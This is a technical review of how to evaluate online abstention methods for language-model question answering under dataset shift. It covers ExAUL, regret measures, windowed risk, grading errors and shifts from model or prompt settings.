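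The baseline, Exp3-IX, is still choosing thresholds almost at random when the questions change. It gets feedback on only one of its 1,000 thresholds per question, so in 15,000 questions it tries each about 15 times on average. At the learning rate its theory prescribes, an advantage of 0.02 per question over that period makes a threshold only about 1.2 times as likely to be chosen as another. Its risk jumps because Natural Questions are harder under most thresholds, and the jump probably has little to do with reliance on an old threshold. The comparison shows the value of learning faster from partial feedback, but it is much weaker evidence of how quickly ExAUL discards what it learned before the change.

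The shift from TriviaQA to Natural Questions is also the one to which ExAUL should respond quickly, according to the reversal argument. The opposite shift is a harder test of whether ExAUL can become less strict. With GPT-5.4, the tied agreement scores mentioned earlier complicate this test because they make abstaining on everything the best policy for Natural Questions at a target of 10%. When Lee and colleagues extended each half to 1.5 million questions, ExAUL and the full-feedback method both learned this policy, but their cumulative risk settled above the target in the first half because it depended on the few answers they had given.

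In a stream of 30,000 questions, ExAUL would move only part of the way toward always abstaining. Based on the reported ties and error rate, always abstaining should gain about 0.019 per question over a threshold that shows only the tied answers. After 15,000 questions, ExAUL would be about 70 times as likely to choose the threshold that abstains on everything as any one that shows only the tied answers, but just one of its 1,000 thresholds abstains on everything, and many can show the tied answers. When the questions switch to TriviaQA, ExAUL has to undo whatever preference for abstaining it has built up. The answer rate on TriviaQA would be more informative about how quickly it does so. A falling risk curve can't show this, since answers to the easier questions would lower cumulative risk anyway.

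Lee and colleagues give exact figures for some related streams of 60,000 questions, which switched abruptly from TriviaQA to Natural Questions but not at the midpoint. When Natural Questions made up 40% of the stream, ExAUL's final risk was 8.3% with GPT-5.4 and 9.4% with Llama-3.1-8B. At 60%, the risks were 9.3% and 10.7%, still near the 10% target. At 80%, they rose to 11.1% and 12.4%.

Another experiment tested a larger change of subject, using GPT-5.4 and MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. Four streams of 30,000 questions switched abruptly between datasets. Two switched between Natural Questions and MedQA, one in each direction, with a target risk of 10%. The other two did the same with TriviaQA and MedQA, with a target of 5%. ExAUL's risk stayed close to the target in all four. It abstained more when the stream moved to MedQA, so it kept its risk down by leaving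 more medical questions unanswered.

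## How can one tell a method that adapts from one that only averages?

ExAUL's final risk came close to the 10% target on most of the streams in the last section. A method could do this by finding a suitable threshold for each dataset (adapting) or by keeping one compromise threshold whose errors balance out (averaging), so a tester needs other measurements to tell which it did.

### The same total from different policies

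A fixed threshold only averages. Its expected final risk is the same on all three balanced streams, no matter how badly it suits one of the datasets.

The table applies three policies to a balanced stream made from the invented sets A (easy) and B (hard), with a target of 10%.

| Policy | Risk on A | Answer rate on A | Risk on B | Answer rate on B | Risk overall | Answer rate overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
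| Averaging: answers high or medium scores throughout | 4.9% | 90% | 16.6% | 70% | 10.0% | 80% |
| Adapting: answers everything on A, only high scores on B | 9.4% | 100% | 8.0% | 40% | 9.0% | 70% |
| Strict: answers only high scores throughout | 2.0% | 70% | 8.0% | 40% | 4.2% | 55% |

Judged by the last two columns, averaging is better than adapting, because it meets the target and answers more questions. No rule based on the dataset and the score level can answer more questions at an overall risk of 10%. Ranked by error rate, the six groups of answers are high scores on A (2%), high on B (8%), medium on A (15%), medium on B (28%), low on A (50%) and low on B (60%). If the system answers the groups in this order, overall risk reaches 10.0% after the fourth, and the averaging policy answers exactly those four groups.

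Averaging is the right policy for someone who cares only about the total, but a user who asks only B questions will get a wrong answer about one time in six. Averaging counts as a failure only if the target is meant to hold for each kind of question, not just for all of them together.

The strict policy meets the target on both datasets without moving its threshold, so low risk on each dataset doesn't prove that a method has adapted. The answer rate on A distinguishes the two policies, at 70% for the strict policy and 100% for the adapting one.

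Plots of cumulative risk can hide averaging too. On an abrupt stream that starts with A, the averaging policy's cumulative risk starts at 4.9% and reaches 10.0% only at the last question, so the curve never crosses the target, although 16.6% of the answers in the second half are wrong. If the stream starts with B, the curve falls from 16.6% to 10.0%, which looks like learning even though the threshold never changes.

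### What happens when the mix changes

An unequal stream makes the difference visible in the total. Suppose that both policies stay as they are while the share of questions from B changes:

| Share of questions from B | Averaging: risk | Averaging: answer rate | Adapting: risk | Adapting: answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.8% | 86% | 9.3% | 88% |
| 40% | 8.9% | 82% | 9.1% | 76% |
| 50% | 10.0% | 80% | 9.0% | 70% |
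| 60% | 11.2% | 78% | 8.9% | 64% |
| 80% | 13.7% | 74% | 8.5% | 52% |

The averaging policy's risk doubles as B becomes more common, because it is a weighted average of 4.9% and 16.6%. The adapting policy's risk has to stay between 8.0% and 9.4%, and its answer rate changes instead.

The adapting policy requires knowing which dataset each question comes from. A method can infer this from its feedback if the questions come in long blocks. If each question comes from A or B at random, a method that sets its threshold before receiving the question has to use the same threshold for both datasets.

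### Unequal mixtures of Natural Questions and TriviaQA

The unequal streams that Lee and colleagues ran, some of whose results appeared earlier, allow a similar comparison. Each had 60,000 questions and a target of 10%. The steady streams mixed the two datasets at random throughout, and the block streams put all the TriviaQA questions first. These are ExAUL's final risks:

| Share from Natural Questions | GPT-5.4, steady | GPT-5.4, blocks | Llama-3.1-8B, steady | Llama-3.1-8B, blocks |
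|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.0% | 7.2% | 8.2% | 8.4% |
| 40% | 8.7% | 8.3% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| 60% | 10.5% | 9.3% | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| 80% | 13.8% | 11.1% | 13.0% | 12.4% |

Risk rises with the share of hard questions, as it does for the averaging policy above, but it stayed at about 16–21% on Natural Questions and 5–7% on TriviaQA. Lee and colleagues attribute the rise to the datasets' difference in difficulty, not to a failure of the method. They point out that being less common did not make a dataset do worse, and that their guarantee covers the whole stream, not each dataset separately.

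The guarantee allows these results. For 60,000 questions and 95% confidence, it permits a risk of 15.3% even if the system answers every question, and more if it abstains. But difficulty alone doesn't explain why the total went over the target, because the method is meant to choose a stricter threshold when questions are harder.

We can test the averaging explanation against the steady streams, where the mix stays the same throughout. A method that only averages should do well on them, provided that some threshold meets the target. In the invented example with 80% from B, answering only when the score is high gives a risk of 6.2%.

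ExAUL's loss limits the selective risk of the best fixed threshold. That threshold has the lowest total loss, so it must do at least as well as one that always abstains. It can do so only if it answers nothing or its selective risk is at most α + 1/λ, which is 10.4% for 60,000 questions. The 13.8% and 13.0% at the bottom of the table are well above this limit.

On the hardest steady streams, ExAUL did worse than a perfect averager would have. Either 60,000 questions were too few for it to learn a good threshold or, with GPT-5.4, tied scores left no useful threshold to learn. A failure to adapt can't be the cause, because these streams didn't change.

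Risk stayed roughly constant within each dataset, which also suggests that the threshold changed little with the mix. If ExAUL had become much stricter as Natural Questions became more common, risk should have fallen within both datasets. But the ranges combine results from different streams and both models, so a fall of a few points might not be visible.

No single threshold could have suited both datasets in a steady mix. Lai and Raskutti describe the same problem with prediction sets, where one global setting can make sets too wide for easy cases and too narrow for hard ones. Solving it requires a threshold that depends on the question. Lee and colleagues suggest this as an extension, since the only information ExAUL uses about a question is its confidence score.

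Another test is to compare a method's risk in the two orders, since a fixed threshold would have the same expected risk in both. With GPT-5.4 and 80% Natural Questions, ExAUL's risk was 13.8% in the steady order and 11.1% in blocks, so it wasn't behaving like a fixed threshold. The evidence is weaker elsewhere in the table. The gap for Llama at the same mix is 0.6 points, and several other gaps are 0.1 or 0.2 points. If the system answers half the questions, chance alone would typically move the risk of a single run by about 0.2 points.

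Even the gap of 2.7 points doesn't show that ExAUL adapted to the second dataset. All its thresholds are equally likely at the start, so many of its early choices are too loose. In the block order, these early choices fall on TriviaQA, where loose thresholds do less harm. In the steady order with 80% Natural Questions, most of them fall on the harder dataset. A method that learned one compromise between the datasets and then stopped adjusting could therefore also have lower risk in the block order than in the steady one.

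To remove this effect, a tester could compare the last 10,000 Natural Questions items in each order. A method that adapts should be stricter on these items in the block order, where it has been seeing only Natural Questions, than in the steady order, where it also has to allow for TriviaQA. A method that settled on a threshold during the TriviaQA block would instead be looser on them in the block order.

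### Why a long-run guarantee leaves room for averaging

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, compare two aims for prediction sets. One is to keep the chance of covering the correct answer close to the target at every step, given what has happened so far. The other is to keep the share of correct answers covered close to the target on average over time. They call the second guarantee weaker, but it can hold for any sequence of data, whereas the first needs assumptions about the data.

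In the invented example, a stream of 30,000 questions switches abruptly from A to B halfway through. The averaging policy gives 660 wrong answers in the first half, where a 10% risk would allow 1,350, and 1,740 in the second half, where it would allow 1,050. It is 690 errors under the limit on A and 690 over on B, so its risk across the whole stream is exactly 10%.

A tighter guarantee permits less of this. ExAUL's guarantee allows about 2,200 wrong answers above the target in a stream of this length, over three times the excess on B. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) can have a much tighter guarantee. With a step size of 0.05 and a target of 10%, its running total of misses always stays within 19 of one-tenth of the questions so far. The number of misses in any block of 3,000 questions is therefore within 38 of the target of 300, a difference of at most 1.3 percentage points, so ACI has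 little room to offset extra misses in one long block with fewer in another.

But a guarantee this tight makes a method react to chance. Suppose the questions never change and an ideal method has exactly a 10% chance of missing on each one. After 30,000 questions it will have about 3,000 misses, but chance will typically move the total by about 52. A method that must keep its total within 19 of 3,000 therefore has to make its sets larger after a run of bad luck and smaller after a run of good luck, even though the questions haven't changed.

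Gui and colleagues work out how large this cost has to be. They require that after T questions, for every T, the average miss rate is within

$$\kappa\, T^{-\beta}$$

of the target. Here κ is a constant, and β, between 0 and 1, determines how tight the requirement is. They then compare the method with an ideal one that has the right coverage at every step, and count the questions on which one covers the correct answer and the other doesn't. If the questions never change, the lowest count that a method can guarantee grows in proportion to

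$$T^{\max(1/2,\;\beta)}$$

Up to β = 1/2, the requirement does not increase the rate of growth, because any method makes errors of order √T while it learns what the data are like. Above 1/2, the requirement determines the rate. ACI with a fixed step size has β = 1, where the count grows in proportion to T, so the disagreement per question never disappears.

This proof shows that keeping the total on target can conflict with having the right coverage for each question. It concerns prediction sets on unchanging data with full feedback, so it doesn't measure the harm from averaging across a shift. On a shifting stream, we might expect a method that adjusts to keep its total on target to become too cautious on an easy block because it made too many errors on the hard block before it.

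A method can have a long-run guarantee and still follow changes poorly. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2023) tested multivalid conformal prediction (MVP), which chooses its setting from a grid according to how well each value has done so far. Its designers had proved that its coverage reaches the target in the long run. In simulated data, where the best setting at every step was known, MVP did well when nothing changed but failed to follow the best setting when the data drifted or jumped.

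They then used daily volatility for four stocks and plotted coverage over 500-day windows, alongside a baseline with a fixed allowance. MVP's curve often nearly matched the baseline's, so MVP had hardly adjusted to the shifts in those periods. The test is somewhat unfair to MVP because it left out one of the method's main purposes, giving correct coverage within chosen groups of inputs. The fixed baseline is still useful, because without one a tester might credit a method for coverage that stayed stable only because the data barely changed.

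The same study shows that a method can adapt to one kind of change and miss another. AgACI combines several copies of ACI with different step sizes and evaluates them over their whole history. In a simulation where the jumps in the data were small, then large, then small again, AgACI was slow to increase its step size when the jumps grew and never reduced it when they shrank. Gibbs and Candès's method gives recent results more weight, and it followed both changes. But when nothing changed, AgACI and MVP did slightly better, because theirs kept making small adjustments.

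### Regret over short stretches and against a moving threshold

Ordinary regret can't expose a method that holds the best fixed threshold throughout, as noted earlier. Interval regret makes the comparison with the best fixed threshold separately for every stretch of k questions and reports the largest result:

$$\text{interval regret}(k) = \max_{s}\left[\,\sum_{t=s}^{s+k-1} \text{loss}_t(\tau_t) \;-\; \min_{\tau}\sum_{t=s}^{s+k-1}\text{loss}_t(\tau)\right]$$

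Here τₜ is the threshold the method used at question t, and s is the first question of the stretch. The best fixed threshold can now differ for each stretch.

Bhatnagar and colleagues motivate this measure with an example in which prediction sets need a radius of 1 in the first half of a stream and 100 in the second. With a 90% coverage target, their loss is nine times as high for a radius that is too small as for one that is too large by the same amount, so the best fixed radius is 100. A method that always used 100 would have zero regret over the whole stream, even though its radius would be 100 times too large in the first half. Its interval regret over that half would be very high.

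As with windowed risk, the stretch has to be shorter than the blocks. Otherwise, the best single threshold for the stretch may be the same compromise as for the whole stream.

Another option is to compare the method with thresholds that change during the stream:

$$\text{regret against a moving threshold} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{loss}_t(\tau_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{loss}_t(\tau^*_t)$$

The tester has to limit how often or how far the comparison thresholds τ* can move. If the thresholds could change freely at every question, they would let through every right answer and block nearly every wrong one, which no real method could match. A reasonable choice is to let them change only when the dataset changes.

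Take the earlier example of two thresholds, X and Y, where X loses 0.02 less per question on the first dataset and 0.02 more on the second. Suppose a method uses X for all 30,000 questions, and no other threshold does better than these two:

| Stream | Regret against the best fixed threshold | Interval regret over 3,000 questions | Regret against a moving threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 0 | 60 | 300 |
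| Periodic, blocks of 3,000 | 0 | 60 | 300 |
| Gradual | 0 | 54 | 150 |

The moving threshold switches once, at the midpoint, on the abrupt and gradual streams, and nine times on the periodic stream. The gain from switching is smaller on the gradual stream because most stretches contain questions from both datasets.

Gibbs and Candès prove a limit on this kind of regret for prediction sets with full feedback. It applies to any stretch of a length chosen in advance, which was 500 steps in their experiments. Apart from a term for the cost of learning, their limit on the average excess loss grows with

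$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{total movement of the best setting}}{\text{length of the stretch}}}$$

Over a stretch of the same length, nine equal jumps therefore make this part of the limit three times as large as one such jump does. A slow drift counts as much as a single jump of the same total size. The limit applies to loss, and extending it to coverage requires further assumptions, such as that a small change in the setting changes coverage only slightly.

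All forms of regret depend on the loss. On both A and B, ExAUL's loss favors answering only when the score is high, so the strict policy would have zero regret on every block of either set, although its threshold never changes. Interval regret can reveal adaptation only if the best threshold under the tester's loss differs between the datasets.

Worst-window error measures selective risk directly. For windows of w consecutive answers, it is

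$$\max_{\text{windows}}\left|\frac{\text{wrong answers in the window}}{w} - \alpha\right|$$

The tester should count w in answers rather than questions, so that heavy abstention doesn't make some windows noisier than others. The tester should also report the highest and lowest windows separately, because too many errors harm users in one case and needless abstention may harm them in the other.

Even for a perfect method, the worst of many windows will usually have a measured risk above the true risk, by chance. Suppose every answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. If 30,000 answers are divided into 30 windows of 1,000, the worst window will typically have a measured risk of about 12%. If they are divided into 300 windows of 100, the worst will typically be about 19%, which is higher than the averaging policy's true risk on B. Overlapping windows raise the maximum further.

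A tester should therefore simulate a method that errs independently at the target rate over the same number of answers, and compare its error rates across windows with those of the real method. Gibbs and Candès compared the whole distribution of window error rates, not just the worst. On all four stocks, their method's distribution was almost the same as that of a sequence of independent misses with a 10% probability, leaving little room for improvement on this measure.

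### A protocol for separating the two

The tester should first use the stored answers and scores to find the best fixed threshold for each dataset and for the whole stream, which needs no new answers from the language model. The difference in performance between using the best threshold for each dataset and using the best single threshold for the whole stream is the most that a method could gain by adapting its threshold to the dataset. If the same threshold is best throughout, the stream can't test adaptation.

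The tester then runs the method on the stream and on the same questions in random order. The stored answers include those the system withheld, so the tester can calculate every measure below even if the method gets only partial feedback.

| Measure | If the method adapts | If it only averages |
|---|---|---|
| Risk on each dataset | Near or below the target on both | Above the target on the hard one, well below it on the easy one |
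| Answer rate on each dataset | Close to that of the best threshold for that dataset | Too high on the hard one, too low on the easy one |
| Windowed risk after a switch to harder questions | Jumps, then falls back | Jumps and stays high |
| Threshold over time | Moves to a new level after each change | Settles at one level |
| Total loss | Can be lower than that of the best fixed threshold | Can't be lower than that of the best fixed threshold |
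| Same questions in random order | Higher total loss than in long blocks | About the same total loss as in long blocks |

If a method's total loss is clearly lower than that of the best fixed threshold, it must have gained from changing its threshold. A higher loss is harder to interpret, because a method that adapts also incurs extra loss while it learns, both at the start and after each change in the questions. Its total loss can therefore be close to that of the best fixed threshold even when it behaves quite differently, so the tester also needs the results for each dataset.

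Start-up errors can also distort the comparison with a random order, as they may have done in the unequal streams. Running the blocks in both directions and averaging the results reduces this problem. If the method still does worse in blocks than in random order, the changes hurt its performance more than adapting to them helps.

**Recovery time** is the number of questions it takes after a change for windowed results to come close to those of the best threshold for the new dataset. Recovery appears as a fall in risk after a switch to harder questions, but mainly as a rise in the answer rate after a switch to easier ones. In the invented example, a method that moves from B's threshold to A's raises its answer rate on A from 70% to 100%, but its risk also rises from 2.0% to 9.4%, so a tester who looked only at risk might mistake this recovery for a failure.

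Recovery time also determines whether adapting is worthwhile. Just after a switch from A to B, the adapting policy still answers everything and gets 29.6% wrong, while the averaging policy gets 16.6% wrong. In blocks of 3,000 questions, the adapting policy is safer for users who ask only B questions only if it corrects its threshold within 625 questions.

When the mix of questions changes gradually, there is no single moment from which to measure recovery. The tester can instead find the points where the best threshold for the current mix changes, and measure how long the method takes to follow each change. In the invented example, these points are around questions 890 and 15,000.

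A plot of a method's threshold over time can be hard to interpret, because different thresholds can select the same answers when scores are coarse, and ExAUL draws its threshold at random each time. A more useful plot would show the share of a fixed sample of questions that the method would answer at each point, given its current probability of drawing each threshold. Because the sample is fixed, any change in the curve comes from the method, not from the incoming questions. Using a separate sample from each dataset would also show whether a method that has become stricter on hard questions also declines more easy ones.

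**A restarted learner** shows how much the method's memory of earlier questions holds it back. The tester runs a second copy that starts afresh whenever the dataset changes, then compares the two on the new questions. If the original does about as well as the copy, its memory isn't holding it back. If the copy does much better, the original is forgetting too slowly. If both miss the target, better forgetting won't solve the problem, and the tester should look at the confidence score, the feedback or the speed of learning. The original can also do better than the copy if some of what it learned on the first dataset applies to the second.

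The restarted copy of ExAUL should at first keep the original's learning rate and λ, which depend on the length of the stream. If the tester restarted it halfway through 30,000 questions and recalculated these settings for the remaining 15,000, the learning rate would rise from 0.015 to 0.021 and λ would fall from 173 to 122. The comparison would then mix the effects of forgetting and of the new settings. A second run with the recalculated settings would show how much they matter.

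A method may only react to its latest results, loosening its threshold after a few right answers and tightening it after a wrong one, so that its errors in the two directions cancel out. Gibbs and Candès tested for this by grouping the steps by the setting in use and computing coverage within each group. A method that only reacts would cover too often at its most cautious settings and too rarely at its least cautious ones. Their method's coverage stayed close to 90% in most groups.

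For abstention, the tester can group answers by the threshold the system was using when it gave them. If the system loosens its threshold only when questions are easier, risk will be similar at loose and strict thresholds, as with the adapting policy's 9.4% and 8.0%. If the system switched between the same two thresholds at random while answering questions from B, risk would be 29.6% at the loose threshold and 8.0% at the strict one. A method with a single threshold puts all its answers in one group, and the risk for that group can match the target even when the risk on B is 16.6%, so this check can't replace measuring risk on each dataset.

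## What can make the result of such a test misleading?

A method can miss its target on a stream for reasons unrelated to how it sets its threshold, or seem to meet the target when it hasn't. The cause may lie in the confidence score, the grading, the feedback, the model, the tester's choice of settings or the datasets.

### A target that no threshold can reach

The clearest case is the tie for the top score described earlier. It covers 44.5% of GPT-5.4's answers to Natural Questions, and 14.8% of those tied answers are wrong. With a 10% target, the loss that ExAUL uses averages 0.147 for a tied answer the system shows and 0.105 for one it withholds. About 39% of the remaining answers are wrong, so abstaining on every question has the lowest total loss, and ExAUL moves towards doing that.

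A system takes time to adjust, and the errors it makes meanwhile still count towards its selective risk, the share of its answers that are wrong. Suppose the target is 10%, and a system answers 500 questions, gets 100 wrong, and then abstains on the other 29,500. Its selective risk stays at 20% because it gives no more answers that could lower it. The violation, however, counts only the 50 wrong answers over the limit and spreads them over all 30,000 questions, which gives 0.17%. Lee and colleagues bound the violation, so their guarantee can hold while selective risk is twice the target. In an extreme case they describe, the model is always wrong, so a single early answer makes selective risk 100% even if the system abstains from then on.

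A tester can check in advance whether a target is reachable by computing selective risk at every threshold from stored answers, separately for each dataset. In a small sample, the observed risk can be low by chance. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a rule that puts an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each threshold, then picks the most permissive threshold whose bound is within the target. If 5 of 100 labelled answers above a threshold are wrong, the 95% upper bound is about 10.2%, so an observed rate of 5% isn't quite enough to show that a 10% target is met. If no threshold passes, either the target is out of reach or the sample is too small.

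*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) combines an entropy-based measure of uncertainty with a predicted probability that the answer is correct, using a logistic regression trained on separate questions. Two answers with the same entropy can then get different scores.

Drawing more samples may not expose a confident wrong answer. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected wrong answers to which instruction-tuned models gave a length-normalised probability of at least 0.95, then sampled ten more answers to each question. In 68.4% of cases, the model kept repeating the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.78 on the models before instruction training and 0.51 afterwards, which is close to guessing.

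### Errors in the grading

Lee and colleagues compared their grader, GPT-5.4-nano, with human labels only on about 4,300 responses to Natural Questions from an earlier study, not on TriviaQA or MedQA. The 91.69% agreement leaves a disagreement rate of 8.3%, which is large beside a target of 10%. If r is the true selective risk, m the share of right answers marked wrong and f the share of wrong answers marked right, then

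$$\text{measured risk} = r(1-f) + (1-r)\,m$$

If the true risk is 10% and m and f are both 8.3%, the measured risk is 16.6%. If all the errors went in one direction and the measured risk were 10%, the true risk could be anywhere from 1.7% to 18.3%.

Grading errors can also make a model seem to get worse when the questions change. Suppose a model gets 5% of its shown answers wrong on both dataset A and dataset B. The grader marks all of those wrong, but it also marks 3% of the right answers wrong on A and 10% on B. Measured risk then rises from 7.9% to 14.5% when the stream switches from A to B, although the model is equally accurate on both.

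To see how ExAUL copes with bad feedback, Lee and colleagues deliberately flipped some of it, on streams of 30,000 Natural Questions items with a target of 20%. They flipped feedback in both directions, only from right to wrong, or only from wrong to right. These are the selective risks:

| Model | Feedback flipped | No flips | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Both directions | 18.1% | 17.9% | 19.1% | 22.9% |
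| GPT-5.4 | Right to wrong | 18.1% | 17.7% | 19.9% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Wrong to right | 18.1% | 18.2% | 18.5% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Both directions | 19.9% | 19.7% | 19.3% | 19.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Right to wrong | 19.9% | 19.3% | 18.7% | 18.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wrong to right | 19.9% | 20.4% | 20.8% | 22.3% |

In the Llama results, extra complaints make the system stricter and missing complaints make it looser, as expected. With GPT-5.4, however, marking right answers wrong raised the risk, probably because of tied scores. If 5% of right answers get a thumbs-down, the tied answers appear wrong 19.1% of the time, which is still within the target. That rate rises to 23.3% at 10% and 31.8% at 20%. The target then appears unreachable, so ExAUL moves towards abstaining on everything, and its risk depends on the few answers it gave before.

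Lee and colleagues computed these risks from the grader's original labels, so the table doesn't show the grader's mistakes. The flips were also independent of the confidence score, but real grading errors may not be. Kamath and colleagues found that many confident answers marked wrong were acceptable, which suggests that such errors can be concentrated among high-scoring answers.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows how grading errors can distort comparisons between confidence scores. Errors that are independent of the scores add noise and can pull AUROC towards 0.5, but they don't systematically favour any score. If the errors and a score depend on the same thing, such as answer length, the ranking of scores becomes biased. For example, a grader based on word overlap tends to reject long answers, and multiplying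 token probabilities gives long answers low confidence. The score then seems to detect wrong answers even where the grader has rejected correct ones.

The choice of grader can change how uncertainty measures rank. One study tested eight measures on four datasets and four models, changing only the grader, and the ranking changed. Answer length alone was competitive under graders based on word overlap or embeddings, but came last when language models graded the answers. The language-model graders agreed most closely with human graders on 450 samples.

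Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same language model for both the confidence score and the grading, because its mistakes could then affect both. Lee and colleagues grade answers with GPT-5.4-nano, which they also name as an example of a model that can judge whether sampled answers agree. In a further test on long answers, GPT-5.4-nano wrote the responses, split them into claims and judged the claims. The confidence score was the probability of the word "True", apparently from the same model. A tester can reduce this risk by grading with a different model and having people check a sample from each dataset, including plenty of high-scoring answers.

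### Feedback that abstention removes

ExAUL gets no rating when it abstains, and it can use a rating only for thresholds that would also have shown the answer. A system that has become strict therefore keeps getting ratings for high-scoring answers but gets few for lower-scoring ones, so it has little evidence of how often those are right.

Suppose 10% of questions score between 0.5 and 0.6, and the system draws a threshold low enough to show those answers only 2% of the time. Over 30,000 questions, it gets about 60 ratings for that group, compared with 3,000 under full feedback. If 20% of the answers are wrong, the estimated error rate is typically off by about 5 percentage points with 60 ratings and 0.7 with 3,000. The small constant in ExAUL's update also makes the estimated losses of these low thresholds too small by a little over a quarter on average, which makes the system slightly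 more likely to show such answers.

Missing feedback slows learning, but it doesn't always lead to too much abstention. In their test on long answers, Lee and colleagues ran 3,528 claims through each method five times, with a target of 30%:

| Method | Selective risk | Claims withheld |
|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 47.8% | 0% |
| Exp3-IX, one threshold updated per claim | 35.6% | 41.5% |
| ExAUL | 25.4% | 68.2% |
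| Full feedback | 21.1% | 73.8% |

The methods with less feedback withheld fewer claims. They all start with every threshold equally likely and become stricter as they learn from errors. On a short stream, a high answer rate may therefore just mean that a method is learning slowly.

A tester can measure how much missing feedback hurts performance by running a version of the system that receives full feedback on the same stream, and can count how many ratings the original system received in each range of scores. In a deployed system, a human reviewer could grade a small random sample of the withheld answers, which would supply the missing information without showing users low-confidence answers.

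### A change in the score or the model

ExAUL learns which thresholds work well for a particular score, and those thresholds lose their meaning if the score changes. In the earlier test that switched the score from agreement to token probability halfway through, ExAUL kept the weights it had learned on the old scale and had to correct them using new feedback. This is consistent with its better results on longer streams.

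Lee and colleagues also replaced about half of GPT-5.4's scores on Natural Questions, chosen at random, with random numbers. Risk stayed near the 20% target, but the system abstained more. About half of the answers tied at the top score kept it. These covered about 22% of questions, and 14.8% of them were wrong, so the system could still meet the target. If every score had been random, 28.2% of answers would have been wrong at any threshold, and a method could have met the target only by abstaining on every question.

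The same model can also produce different scores under different settings. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested this with prediction sets on eight small open models and four datasets. They used 12 combinations of quantization (16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions) and temperature (four values from 0.5 to 2). Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Temperature controls how strongly the model concentrates probability on the most likely tokens.

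Lowering the temperature can push a correct answer out of a prediction set. Suppose two one-token options have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1, and the set includes any option with a probability of at least 0.35. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become 0.69 and 0.31. If the second option is correct, the set no longer includes it, even though the question and the model's ranking of the options are the same.

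Doula and Mühlhäuser fixed the deployed model at 4 bits and temperature 0.5, then set the cut-off using each of the 12 combinations in turn. The target was 90% coverage. These are averages over the eight models:

| Dataset | Same settings for calibration and use | Average of the 11 other combinations | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
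| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

The effect also varied between models and was sometimes reversed. On DBpedia-14, a dataset for sorting texts into topics, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had higher coverage with mismatched settings (94.6%) than with matching ones (90.8%). One remedy is to calibrate under every combination and use the most inclusive cut-off, which restored coverage in nearly all cases. On MMLU-Pro, the sets then held about 6 to 9 options on average, out of at most ten, but they were already nearly that large with matching settings.

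A fixed abstention threshold has a similar weakness, although the audit doesn't measure abstention. Lowering the temperature raises the probabilities of the model's most likely tokens, so more answers pass the threshold.

Further training can do the same on a larger scale. Huang and colleagues compared five models before and after instruction training on 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, another set of factual questions. At a threshold of 0.95, the selective risk calculated from their counts was 2.6% to 3.9% before the training and 10.5% to 25.6% after. A developer who switched to the instruction-tuned version and kept that threshold would have exceeded a 10% risk target with all five models.

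If the model version and the dataset change at the same time, a tester can't tell which change caused the errors. Running the same questions through both versions of the model would separate the two effects.

### Settings chosen with knowledge of the stream

ExAUL's learning rate and λ, the weight on risk, both depend on the length of the stream, which the developer of a deployed system usually doesn't know in advance. If ExAUL had been set up for 180,000 questions instead of 30,000 in the earlier example of an abrupt stream, its learning rate would have been 0.006 instead of 0.015, and by the midpoint one threshold would have been only about 6 times as likely as the other, instead of 95 times.

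Lee and colleagues also prove a regret bound for a learning rate that shrinks as questions arrive, so the rate can be set without knowing the total number of questions. For 30,000 questions and 95% confidence, the bound rises from about 2,070 to about 2,920. A developer using this version without knowing the total would still need another way to choose λ.

A method has an even bigger advantage if its design relies on knowing when the questions change. On a stream that switches abruptly at the midpoint, a method that restarts every 15,000 questions has no outdated memory because a restart coincides with the switch. If the switch came at question 10,000, the method would use weights from the wrong dataset for the next 5,000 questions. Choosing a memory length after seeing the stream gives a similar advantage, because the best length depends on how often the questions change.

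Testers can also unintentionally use the test answers for tuning. Lee and colleagues suggest raising λ when a confidence score is badly calibrated. This is reasonable if the tester discovers the problem on other data. But a tester who sees a high risk on the stream, raises λ and reports only the second run has used the test to choose the setting. Their test with feedback from ROUGE-L, a word-overlap measure, has a smaller version of this problem. They chose a separate cut-off for each dataset and model so that the overall error rate matched that of the better labels, but a system relying on ROUGE-L alone wouldn't have those labels.

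The tester should choose settings using questions outside the test and tune every method to the same extent. The tester should also vary the length of the stream and the point where the questions change, since a method might otherwise do well only because the change comes at the midpoint.

### Answer format and memorised questions

Search queries, trivia and exam questions differ in style as well as subject. If a model's confidence depends on the style of a question or the form of the expected answer, switching datasets can change the scores even when the model has equal knowledge of both subjects.

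Huang and colleagues measured how much the prompt format alone can matter, on questions that included TriviaQA. They gave instruction-tuned models the same questions either in the usual chat format or as plain text to complete, and counted wrong answers with a probability of at least 0.95:

| Model | Chat format | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1,630 | 864 |
| Qwen3-8B | 924 | 378 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 637 | 108 |

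The model's weights and the questions are the same within each row. A tester who used a different prompt for each dataset could therefore create a shift in confidence and mistake it for a difference in knowledge. To check for this, the tester can use one prompt throughout and rewrite a sample of questions from each dataset in the style of the other. If the scores change with the style, some of the shift comes from the format.

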